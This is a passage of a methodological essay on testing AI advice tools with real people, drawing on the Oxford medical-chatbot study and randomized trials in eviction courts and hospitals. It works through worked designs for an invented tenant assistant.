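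Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. Bean and colleagues collected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but across scenarios their exam scores were largely unrelated to their users' scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

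### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers kept every conversation and used GPT-4o to list the conditions the chatbots mentioned. This provides a measurement between the model's score when tested alone and the participant's final answer.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant condition in the participant's final answer |
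|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

In roughly three in ten cases, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition. In another third of cases, it mentioned one, but the participant did not write it down.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the whole conversation did, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the participant followed them.

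In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused its reply on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one reply, a model advised a participant in Britain to call part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

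In the most alarming example, two people were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, so the failure, which the researchers treat as inconsistency, was partly due to missing information. Still, a stiff neck with a terrible headache should have prompted more caution, and a doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly.

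Participants then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as human and confident. Others caught its errors, including one who corrected Llama 3 when it misread kidney-stone symptoms and led it to the right conclusion.

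### Coding a conversation stage by stage

Thirty transcripts are enough to find the kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each one is. If 16 of 30 people leave something out, the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 70%. A team that plans to fix its system needs more transcripts and a coding sheet written in advance.

For the invented eviction assistant, suppose that participants play a tenant whose landlord accepted a part payment last week and whose court papers arrived nine days ago. They receive the papers as a tenant would, but they can't paste the story into the chat, because a real tenant has no written story to paste. For each conversation, a coder answers these questions:

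1. Did the participant mention the part payment and the date the papers came, either unprompted or when asked?
2. Given what it knew by then, did the assistant state the right deadline and the right next step?
3. Did the participant's own final answer contain that deadline and that step?

Two people should code the first two stages independently, without seeing the participants' final answers, because a coder who knows that a participant failed tends to find a reason for the failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 36 of 100 participants end with the right answer, the same proportion as in a control group using a search engine. This null result could have very different causes.

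| Invented result (of 100 participants) | Gave the facts | Also got the right advice | Also gave the right final answer | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 36 | Have the assistant ask for the missing facts |
| B | 90 | 40 | 36 | Correct its knowledge of the court's rules |
| C | 90 | 85 | 36 | Put one clear instruction first and cut the alternatives |

A better language model might fix B but do little for C. Without the coding, the team would see only that both had a result of 36 and would have to guess how they differed.

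The counts show where the loss occurs, but they do not prove that a repair will recover it. People who leave out the part payment may also be the ones who would misread a complete answer. Assigning the repair at random tests whether it helps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) did this with 802 US adults, using two chatbots built on the same language model. One was designed to collect the person's medical background, explain what to expect from an appointment and draw up questions for the clinician. The other had minimal instructions. The structured version helped more, and because the model was the same, the difference came from how the chatbot ran the conversation. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either version is better than preparing without one. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations also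 had no significant correlation with participants' own, so a team might choose a different repair depending on whose ratings it used.

Another possible fix is to train users. Flashman (2026) argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that the public needs to be taught how to use these tools. A trial gives some support to the idea that users' knowledge matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, and those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But medical school teaches far more than a leaflet on writing prompts can. An assistant that asks about the part payment also helps untrained tenants.

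### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Recruiting people takes time and money, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested whether this would produce the same results as testing with people. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations.

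The simulated patients did better than the real participants, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition and 57.3% choosing the right level of care. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

An inflated average would be tolerable if the simulation still showed which scenarios people find hard, but it did this poorly. In a good simulation, a scenario on which simulated patients score ten points higher would also be about ten points easier for people. For the level of care, people scored only two to three points higher on such a scenario, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the top of their ranges is only about six points.

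Later work suggests some reasons. A simulated patient has the whole case in its instructions and tends to volunteer it. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people used 34 words for each piece of information they had to convey, 40% fewer than any of the simulators. A third of people's messages only repeated what they had already written. The gap is wider in *PSI-Bench* (2026), which compares real and simulated patients with depression. The real patients wrote about 18 words per message and the simulated ones between 64 and 319. Vocabulary also varied less between simulated patients than between real ones. A simulator also keeps its medical knowledge when told to play a layperson, which probably helps it choose the right condition from a list.

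Developers are trying to make simulated users behave more like real people. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes simulated patients told to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, and when it started. Clinicians found them more realistic than the originals. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the medical facts of 200 cases fixed and varies the simulated person's trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. These changes make sense because they target the stage before any advice arrives, where the Oxford participants lost most. But a simulated patient can seem realistic to a clinician and still succeed where people fail, so developers still need to compare simulated and human results scenario by scenario, as the Oxford team did. They would have to repeat that comparison for tenants dealing with court papers.

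### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The three models tested in the Oxford study date from 2024 and are far behind those people use in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit or the gap between the models' scores and users' results would widen. No repeat of the experiment with current models was known by early December 2026. At the end of November, Flashman still described the Oxford study as the largest of its kind.

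A larger study finished collecting data in July 2025, but no results have come to light. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan enrolled 6,360 people, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025). Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, guessed up to three causes and a level of care, and then revised those guesses using either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The first guess is a useful addition to the Oxford design because it shows how much each person's answers changed.

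The results, when they appear, will need careful reading for two reasons. The trial record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), shows that the team registered the trial more than four months after data collection ended, so the registration cannot prove that they chose their outcomes in advance. They also excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search-engine arm or under six in the chatbot arm. Chatting may well take longer than searching, but a hasty participant who took five minutes would be kept in the search-engine arm and excluded from the chatbot arm, which could leave the chatbot arm with more careful people.

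Newer models tested without users still show at least one of the old faults. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when researchers entered the same cases repeatedly, GPT-5 gave the right recommendation on some attempts and a wrong one on others in 42% of the cases. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies in a test of 60 vignettes, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test itself may explain some of those errors, because *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure in such studies to how testers ask the questions. None of these studies shows how laypeople would do with these systems.

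Nobody has yet shown whether the gap has narrowed. A model that asks good follow-up questions could recover much of what the Oxford participants left out. The comparison with web search has also changed, because few search engines showed AI-written summaries in autumn 2024, while a control group told to search the web today would get some of its answers from AI.

### What an invented case leaves out

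The participants responded to invented cases, not their own symptoms, although the University of Oxford announced the results as a warning for people "seeking help with their own medical symptoms". They received £2.25 each and lost nothing by choosing the wrong level of care. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that this removed the urgency and stress of a real illness. This could bias the results in either direction, because fear might make a real patient describe every symptom and ask again, or stop reading at the first reassuring sentence.

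People who actually have the problem can also tell the assistant different things than participants working from a scenario. If the assistant asks whether the pain gets worse when lying down, a patient can lie down and check, but a participant can't answer unless the scenario covers it. But the scenario puts the symptoms into words, which a patient has to do alone. A real tenant can look for the receipt, but may be too embarrassed to mention a lodger the lease forbids.

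Real problems also last longer than one session. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of patients using chatbots during real illnesses, participants recorded in a diary which AI tools they had consulted that day, why, and how the conversation had affected their mood. A tenant might likewise ask the assistant on Monday, hear something different from a neighbour on Wednesday and consult the assistant again the night before the hearing.

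People may not do what they say they will, and participants in a vignette study can pick "see a doctor" or "file an answer" without having to get an appointment or deal with a clerk. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on stated intentions. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both the care patients intended to seek after using a symptom checker and the care they actually sought. Researchers can also run randomized trials inside the institution, as in the Chinese hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* (2026).

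### What to settle before the field trial

In the invented city, a vignette study would cover the first three of the five steps between advice and a saved home: giving the facts, getting a good answer and understanding it. It would be cheap. The Oxford study paid its participants about £2,900 in total and collected its data in less than eight weeks. The city could compare several versions of the assistant, drop the weak ones and fix problems in the best before any tenant relied on it. It could first use simulated tenants to catch errors that anyone can check against the court's rules, such as a wrong deadline, but it should not use them to choose the best version.

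The city should decide before this test what results would justify a field trial. It might require that people with the assistant state the right deadline and next step more often than people using their usual sources. It might also set a limit on dangerous errors, such as telling a tenant to ignore the papers. The researchers should count these errors separately, because the average result can be good even when some advice is dangerous.

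A version that fails should normally be repaired, unless the vignette itself may have caused the failure, for instance by leaving out facts participants needed to answer the assistant's questions. A small supervised pilot with real tenants, in which a lawyer checks every reply before the tenant acts on it, could show whether the vignette was at fault. A version that passes is ready only for a field trial, because the test shows whether participants can write down the right deadline, not whether they would take a morning off work to meet it.

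## Specifying the help and choosing the comparison arms

Greiner and Pattanayak complain that earlier studies of legal representation largely failed to define the help they were measuring, especially the stage of the case at which the lawyer stepped in. Many of the studies looked only at cases that reached a hearing. That makes sense only if lawyers have no influence on which cases get that far, but lawyers settle cases, talk clients out of weak ones and make sure their other clients turn up. Studies of bankruptcy used the files of people who had managed to start and sustain a case, which left out anyone who gave up on the forms because they had no lawyer. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for cases and people missing from the data in these ways.

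Before a randomized trial starts, researchers have to decide exactly what each arm will receive and when. In the Harvard trial, both the offer of representation and the list of other offices came after the claims adjuster's ruling and before the judge's hearing. Researchers need to define "access to AI" at least as precisely as "a lawyer", because a developer can change an AI system overnight.

### What to fix before the first tenant enrols

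| Part of the help | What the invented city writes down |
|---|---|
| Model and version | One dated version of a named language model, with its settings |
| Instructions | The full hidden instructions, including an order to ask when the papers came and whether the landlord has accepted any payment |
| Tools | The assistant can read photographed papers, look up the local court's rules and fill in the answer form, but cannot search the web |
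| Language | English and Spanish, with a lawyer checking test conversations in both |
| Human back-up | A paralegal phones within one working day if the tenant asks, or if the deadline is less than two days away |
| Moment of the offer | A letter with a personal access code, posted the day after the landlord files the case |

Small technical choices can matter as much as the choice of model. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a student-built chatbot that interviewed tenants with disabilities and drafted letters to their landlords. In a long conversation, the model could lose an early request, such as permission to keep a support animal, and still write a fluent letter that left it out. To address this, the students stored each fact separately as the tenant gave it. The chatbot with this change is a different intervention from the chatbot without it,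 even though both use the same model.

What help is still possible depends on when it is offered. Students in the same class built one tool to find defects in eviction notices and prepare an answer, and another for tenants who had already lost by default and wanted the court to reopen the case. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* (Greiner and Griffin, 2026) reports that three judges at the Albuquerque courthouse each hear twenty eviction cases between about 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning. That leaves about six minutes a case, so an assistant offered in the corridor could do little more than prepare a tenant for the hearing.

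*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two medical checklists for trials of AI systems. SPIRIT-AI, for trial plans, requires researchers to state the system's intended use, its input data, how people interact with it and what will happen if the model is updated. CONSORT-AI, for final reports, adds 14 items to the standard list for randomized trials. Both assume a medical setting and a product that stays the same.

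### When the model changes during the trial

Chatbots often change. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind. One of them, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests. The provider had updated it under the same name, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

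Freezing the version gives the clearest result, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it. The provider must then promise to keep that version running until the last tenant has finished. Two years later, the city may also find that it has tested a product nobody would choose any more. A complete freeze would be irresponsible if the court changed its deadlines or the assistant turned out to be giving dangerous advice. The city should therefore freeze the language model, let lawyers correct the legal content, and write down in advance which faults would justify an emergency repair.

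The alternative is to let the provider update the model and record which version each tenant used. As long as the city keeps assigning tenants at random, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Paskov and colleagues make the same point, and warn of serious problems when participants get different versions at the same time without the researchers' knowledge. Even with the versions recorded, researchers can learn little about whether an update helped. If the update comes halfway through, the uncertainty about the change in the assistant's effect is twice as large as the uncertainty about its average effect. The change might also be due to something else that happened in the same month, such as the arrival of a new judge or a change in the rent laws.

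To learn whether the update helped, the city has to run both versions at the same time and randomly assign each tenant to one of them. Maintaining two systems costs more, and each version gets only some of the tenants in the arm. The city also can't do this if the old version has a known dangerous fault. For most field trials, the best choice seems to be to freeze the model but allow corrections to its legal content, and to randomize between versions only if an update is large enough to change the city's decision.

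### What each comparison would show

An expert cited by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that the effect of an AI tool always depends on what it is compared with. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to code completion. A trial of a specialised assistant can also measure quite different things, depending on the comparison chosen.

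| The other arm receives | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, so people use their usual resources | Does offering the assistant improve on the present situation? |
| A list of legal-aid offices | Does it do more than send people to existing services? |
| Printed self-help material | Does it do more than the same information on paper? |
| A general chatbot | Does the specialised design add anything to a tool people can already get? |
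| A human adviser | Could it replace a person? |
| The assistant and a human adviser | Is the adviser's time still worth paying for? |
| A conversation without advice | Does the advice matter, or only the attention? |

A city deciding whether to pay for an assistant would naturally compare it with the resources people usually use, as the Oxford study did. But tenants have to be told about the assistant, and the message may itself have an effect, as the letters in the Boston debt trial did. If one arm gets a clear letter with a link to the assistant and the other gets nothing, the letter's effect may be mistaken for the assistant's. Sending both arms the same letter, but including the link in only one, solves this.

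A general chatbot is a demanding comparison for a specialised product. WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights* (2026) reports on a specialised assistant that a Florida legal-aid firm opened to the public in February 2026 to answer questions about eviction notices and repairs. Tenants who never find the firm's website can put the same questions to a general chatbot, and only a trial can show which of the two serves them better.

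"AI with a human" can mean a tenant who uses the assistant and can reach a paralegal, or an adviser who uses AI that the client never sees. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, tested the second arrangement with a chatbot that explains benefit rules to caseworkers, and used random assignment for part of its evaluation. A good result there would not show that claimants could use the chatbot alone. The comparison arm with a conversation but no advice, such as a chat about hobbies, is most useful when the outcome is how people feel, and would be of little use to a court.

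Every added arm takes participants from the others, so researchers should rank the comparisons before they start. *The Effects of Legal Assistance on Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2023), a registered trial in Memphis, has three arms: full legal assistance, a single counselling session, and neither. The researchers named their primary and secondary comparisons in advance, partly because they did not know how many tenants they could help.

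### When "no worse than a human" is the right aim

An assistant that costs a few cents a session and answers at midnight can be worth having even if it only does about as well as a paralegal, because the city could help many more tenants for the same money. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial to test whether a new treatment is about as good as an existing one. Before the trial starts, they set a margin, the largest loss in effectiveness they would accept in exchange for the new treatment's other advantages. They call the treatment non-inferior only if the confidence interval excludes any loss larger than the margin.

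Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence, because in a trial as small as the Massachusetts Housing Court one, chance alone could move the gap between the arms by about 14 percentage points in either direction for an outcome that happens half the time.

The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the human help, or an assistant that did nothing could pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier trials in this court found that a paralegal's call raises the share of tenants who keep their homes by 15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 10 to 20. A cautious city takes the lower figure and requires the assistant to preserve at least half of it, which gives a margin of 5 points. The city must then decide whether it can tolerate that margin, which allows up to 50 more lost homes for every 1,000 tenants moved from the paralegal to the assistant. This is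 a value judgement, and tenants and legal-aid lawyers should take part in it before anyone has seen a result.

If 60% of tenants then keep their homes with the paralegal and 59% with the assistant, the conclusion depends on the size of the trial. With 500 tenants in each arm, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5, so the city cannot claim that the assistant is no worse. With 1,500, it runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so the city can make that claim.

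This reasoning fails when nobody knows whether the human help works. Even a useless assistant might prove "no worse" than the Harvard clinic's offer. Careless trials also tend to find the assistant "no worse". If tenants in the assistant arm call the paralegal anyway, or if few people in either arm use what they are offered, the two arms' results converge. A third arm with neither kind of help guards against both problems, because it shows whether the paralegal made a difference in this trial.

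The aim is also wrong for people who would otherwise have no adviser. An assistant with half the benefit of a paralegal would fail or barely pass the test above, but it could still help tenants keep their homes when no paralegal will ever call them. For these tenants, the right comparison is the resources they usually use.

### When the control group already uses chatbots

Those usual resources now include AI. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The respondents came from an online panel, so the share in the whole population may differ, but any control group will include people who use chatbots this way.

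If researchers forbid AI instead, people may refuse to take part or withhold tasks, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found. In early 2025 it found that experienced software developers took 19% longer over tasks when they were allowed to use AI. It began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly marked each one "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". By then, METR (2026) reports, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said that they left certain tasks off their lists for fear of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

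In the new estimates, AI saved developers from the first study 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the true saving is larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. If developers stay away or withhold tasks before random assignment, the comparison remains fair but covers only the people and tasks for which AI matters less. If they abandon a task because they have been assigned to do it without AI, the comparison is no longer fair. METR is considering fixed tasks, shorter experiments with higher pay, or randomly assigning each developer to one condition for all their work, though it expects this last design to deter even more of the keenest AI users.

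Paskov and colleagues collected other remedies, such as lending participants laptops that block chatbots, watching for forbidden use, and offering an amnesty so that researchers can leave out the data of people who admit to it. Blocking may work for an afternoon in a laboratory, but a tenant with a hearing in three weeks has a strong reason to use a chatbot and can do so on their own phone. Leaving out those who confess would make matters worse, because it removes people from only one arm, probably the more resourceful ones, and so brings back the selection problem that the lottery was meant to solve.

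Some trials try to recreate a world without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people make chemical or biological weapons, mentions a control group restricted to "2023 level online resources". This control makes sense for measuring everything AI has added. But a city deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know what it would add to the resources tenants already use.

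The field trial should therefore let participants use any other tools, which means it compares the assistant with whatever people would otherwise use. The measured benefit then depends on how many people in the control group use a chatbot, even if the assistant is equally good. Suppose, in the invented city, that 40% of tenants would file an answer without any AI, 46% with a general chatbot and 50% with the assistant. If 16% of the control group use a chatbot, the control group's filing rate is 41% and the assistant appears to add 9 points, assuming everyone offered it uses it. If 80% use one, the rate is almost 45% and the assistant appears to add 5 points.

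If the trial finds no difference between the arms, researchers need a record of chatbot use to tell whether the assistant was weak or the control group was using other chatbots. The assistant's logs cover only the tenants who were offered it, and software that looks for AI-written text in court filings is too unreliable to use instead. Researchers therefore have to ask every arm the same questions at the same time: which tools people used, what they used them for, and whether they did so before or after the deadline. They should ask after the tenant has filed an answer or missed the deadline, because a question about chatbots in the first week might prompt a tenant to use one. They can also invite people to share their conversations, as the UK survey did.

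### Who enters the trial

The Harvard trial covered only people who had called the clinic. Contacting people from a court's list instead would make the result apply to a much wider group, but many of those people would ignore the offer.

In the podcast Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, a researcher on an eviction trial warns that the first people to volunteer may differ from those who come later, in ways related to whether they lose their homes. In Memphis, tenants applied through a website. For a trial of AI, a website would also favour people who are at ease with software, and they may get more out of an assistant. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but to do much better after six months' practice. Researchers can record each tenant's experience with chatbots at enrolment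 and run the lottery separately for the experienced and the inexperienced. This keeps the arms balanced and lets researchers see whether the effect differs between the two groups. Training everyone first would be a mistake unless the city intends to train every tenant afterwards.

Enrolment also has to include a way to find people again. Greiner and Pattanayak gave up on a trial of help with asylum applications partly because each intake interview took a lawyer about a day, and they would have had to interview many more people than the provider could help. They would also have had to give the immigration authorities the names of people in the control group to learn whether they ever applied, which could have exposed some of those people to deportation. Eviction cases are easier to follow because the case number leads to the court file. But a trial that enrols tenants from court files misses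 everyone who moves out after a warning letter, before the landlord sues.

### Letting chance decide who does the choosing

Some legal-aid lawyers object that a lottery prevents them from using one of their skills, which is recognising the cases where help will change the result. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that lawyers can do this after a short interview, and propose a way to test it. A first lottery assigns each eligible client to a "lawyer-chooses" group, where the lawyer decides whom to represent, or a "randomizer-chooses" group, where a second lottery decides. If lawyers choose well, the lawyer-chooses group should do better overall than the other group, even when the people the lawyers turned away are counted.

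The same design, known as double randomization, can test AI triage, in which software decides who gets the scarce human help. Suppose each group in the invented city has 500 tenants and enough lawyers for 100 of them. In every group, 200 tenants would keep their homes without a lawyer, 200 would lose them even with one, and the other 100 would keep them only with a lawyer.

| Who picks the 100 clients | Clients who keep their homes | All 500 who keep their homes |
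|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 60 | 220 (44%) |
| AI that picks the strongest cases | 100 | 200 (40%) |
| AI that picks half its clients well | 80 | 250 (50%) |
| AI that picks perfectly | 100 | 300 (60%) |

The AI in the third row finds 50 tenants who need a lawyer, 30 who would have won anyway and 20 who cannot win. If an AI picked only tenants who would have won anyway, all its clients would win, but it would do worse than a lottery. If the city reported only on clients, this AI would look the same as the perfect one. The city could add another group in which an experienced lawyer chooses the tenants, to see whether the software chooses better than a person.

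All the groups need the same number of lawyers per tenant, or the comparison would measure the amount of help as well as how well clients were chosen. Greiner and Pattanayak note that lawyers may also work harder for clients they picked themselves, and the design cannot easily separate that extra effort from good selection. With AI triage, the city can avoid much of this problem by not telling lawyers whether the software or the lottery sent them a client.

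### What Stanford is randomizing in Los Angeles

The closest real project is a partnership between Stanford Law School and the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. About 47,000 eviction cases were filed there in 2023. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, more than half of the tenants filed no answer that year, about a third of cases ended in default, and roughly 14% of tenants had a lawyer, compared with nearly 92% of landlords.

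Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a randomized trial of the notice the court sends to every tenant who is sued. They registered it on 31 March, the day before the new notices were due to start. The trial covers 20,000 cases in ten arms of about 2,000, with five versions of the notice, each sent with or without text-message reminders. It tests a redesigned notice in plainer language, a link to the case documents, a link to an online tool for filing an answer, and the reminders. None of the arms offers an AI adviser.

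The last digit of the case number determines the arm. The clerk numbers cases in the order landlords file them, so the assignment is as good as random provided that nobody times a filing to get a particular digit. Bernal and Caspi will check that landlords and neighbourhoods are similar across the arms. This method also enrols tenants who would never have asked for help, whom a sign-up page would miss. The trial crosses the reminders with the notices, so each case counts towards the estimates for both. The estimate for reminders therefore compares about 10,000 cases with 10,000 others, whatever notice the tenants received. About 40% of tenants file an answer at baseline, and Bernal and Caspi expect to be able to detect a change of about 2 percentage points from the reminders and 3 from each feature of the notice. The notices were to go out until the end of September 2026, and the trial runs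 to the end of 2027.

The AI tools are separate from the trial and at an earlier stage. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, a description by the funder, Stanford Impact Labs, lists them as pilots alongside it. One is a referral tool that asks people about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help. Another, the "default assistant", helps court staff spot legal errors before the court enters a default judgment. Stanford's article presents it as a tool for eviction cases, but the law school's Rhode Center, which runs the project with Stanford's Legal Design Lab, describes it as a check on debt collectors' requests. The referral tool most resembles an adviser for laypeople, and double randomization would suit it well because it determines where each person is sent.

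### Arms for the invented assistant

The invented city can use much of this. It enrols every tenant whose landlord files a case and assigns each tenant to one of four arms by a lottery on case numbers.

| Arm | Letter in plain language | Assistant | Call from a paralegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The letter gives the deadline and the legal-aid number because it would be hard to defend keeping those from anyone. The city therefore will not learn what the letter itself achieves, but the Los Angeles trial should give some idea. Comparing arms 1 and 2 shows what the assistant adds for tenants who have a good letter and whatever else they can find, including general chatbots. This is the main comparison, so most tenants should be in these two arms. Arms 3 and 4 can be smaller, since paralegals are scarce.

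Arm 3 shows whether the paralegal's call works in this court. Testing whether the assistant alone is no worse than the call is worthwhile only if the call works, and the smaller arms may well have too few tenants for that test. Arm 4 shows whether the combined effect of the call and the assistant equals the sum of their separate effects. The city should not assume that it does when it pools the arms, because a tenant who has talked to a paralegal may have no further use for the assistant.

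The city leaves out a separate arm for general chatbots because many tenants will use one anyway and the questionnaire will record it. Each access code works for only one case, but tenants will still tell neighbours what the assistant said. If a few large buildings account for many of the cases, the city should assign whole buildings to an arm instead of single cases.

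## Offers, use and the number of participants needed

In the field, researchers can usually randomize only the offer of help, not its use. In the invented city, a lottery determines which tenants receive an access code for the assistant, but some tenants won't open the letter, and others will prefer to ask a cousin. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that a clinic cannot ethically force a worker to accept a lawyer, or stop a worker it has turned away from finding one elsewhere. The Oxford researchers, by contrast, could require people in the chatbot arms to use the chatbot at least once, because the illnesses were invented.

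Many people who read drafts of Greiner and Pattanayak's article thought it silly to study offers. They asked the two to compare workers who had a representative with workers who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak never ran that comparison, because it would have brought the selection problem back into a randomized trial.

### Two effects and how they are related

The effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered help and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. Greiner and Pattanayak defend measuring it with two extreme examples. If only 3% of the people to whom an office offers help receive it, the office is wasting effort on people who don't respond, even if those 3% do very well. If 98% of the people it turns away find help elsewhere, its lawyers may be more useful in another kind of case.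 A study that measured only the effect of using the help would miss both facts.

The effect of use is the average effect on people who use the help because of the offer (the complier average causal effect). Suppose that half of the tenants with a code use the assistant, that nobody else can, and that using it raises a tenant's chance of answering the court in time by 10 percentage points. Half of the arm gains 10 points and half gains nothing, so the arm as a whole gains 5. Dividing those 5 points by the take-up of one half recovers the 10:

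*effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using the help in the arm with the offer − share using it in the other arm)*

The subtraction matters when some people in the other arm get the same help anyway, for instance by borrowing a neighbour's code.

The division gives the right answer only if the offer was assigned at random and changes how many people use the help. The offer must not put anyone off using help they would otherwise have used, and one person's offer must not affect another person's outcome. Most importantly, the offer must not change the outcome of anyone who doesn't use it. Suppose the assistant is useless, but a letter about it makes every recipient 2 percentage points more likely to answer in time, simply by reminding them of the case. At 17% take-up, the formula would wrongly show that using the assistant produced a gain of about 12 points (2 ÷ 0.17).

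The city's plan to send both arms the same letter removes most of this problem, but a narrow definition of use can bring it back. If the city counts only tenants who finish a draft answer as users, a tenant who reads the deadline on the first screen and then closes the assistant counts as a non-user, even though the offer helped. The city should therefore count everyone who opens the assistant as a user.

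If the offer has a small effect but use has a large one, this suggests that the assistant works but too few tenants open it. If both effects are small, better invitations will not help.

### Why the Harvard trial could not measure use

At the Harvard clinic, the win rate was 4.7 percentage points higher with an offer, and the offer raised the share of workers with a representative from about 39% to about 90%. Dividing 4.7 by this increase of about 51 points gives an estimated effect of having a representative of about 9 points. But the state agency could not say whether workers who withdrew their appeals had been represented, so the true share in the group without an offer might have been as high as 60%. The estimate would then be about 16 points.

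Greiner and Pattanayak used a statistical model that relaxes some of the formula's less plausible assumptions. To use it, they had to predict which of the workers with an offer would have found help elsewhere if the clinic had turned them down. The recorded traits, such as education and marital status, predicted this poorly, and they doubt that anyone knows which traits would do better. Their 95% interval for the effect of use on winning ran from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they call "so wide as to be useless". With the same model, they did find a clear delay: having a representative multiplied the length of a case by between 1.5 and 2.4. So their doubts are mostly about what 207 cases and a few background variables can support, though these were enough to detect an effect as large as the delay.

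An AI trial has one advantage here, because the assistant's logs record exactly who opened it.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The large hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* measured both effects for an AI adviser. It ran in June and early July 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where patients book directly with specialists and see them for about nine minutes.

The researchers first randomly selected 62 of the hospital's 179 doctors and offered a medical chatbot to none of their patients. For the other 117 doctors, they randomized each online booking to determine whether the patient would receive a personal link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use it. These 117 doctors had 5,828 completed visits with the offer and 5,838 without it, and the other 62 doctors had 6,010 visits.

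Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

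The last column is the third column divided by take-up. For prescriptions, 4.6 ÷ 0.171 is 26.9, which rounds to the reported 27. The effect on return visits is marginally significant. Total spending did not change detectably, because spending on drugs fell while spending on tests seemed to rise.

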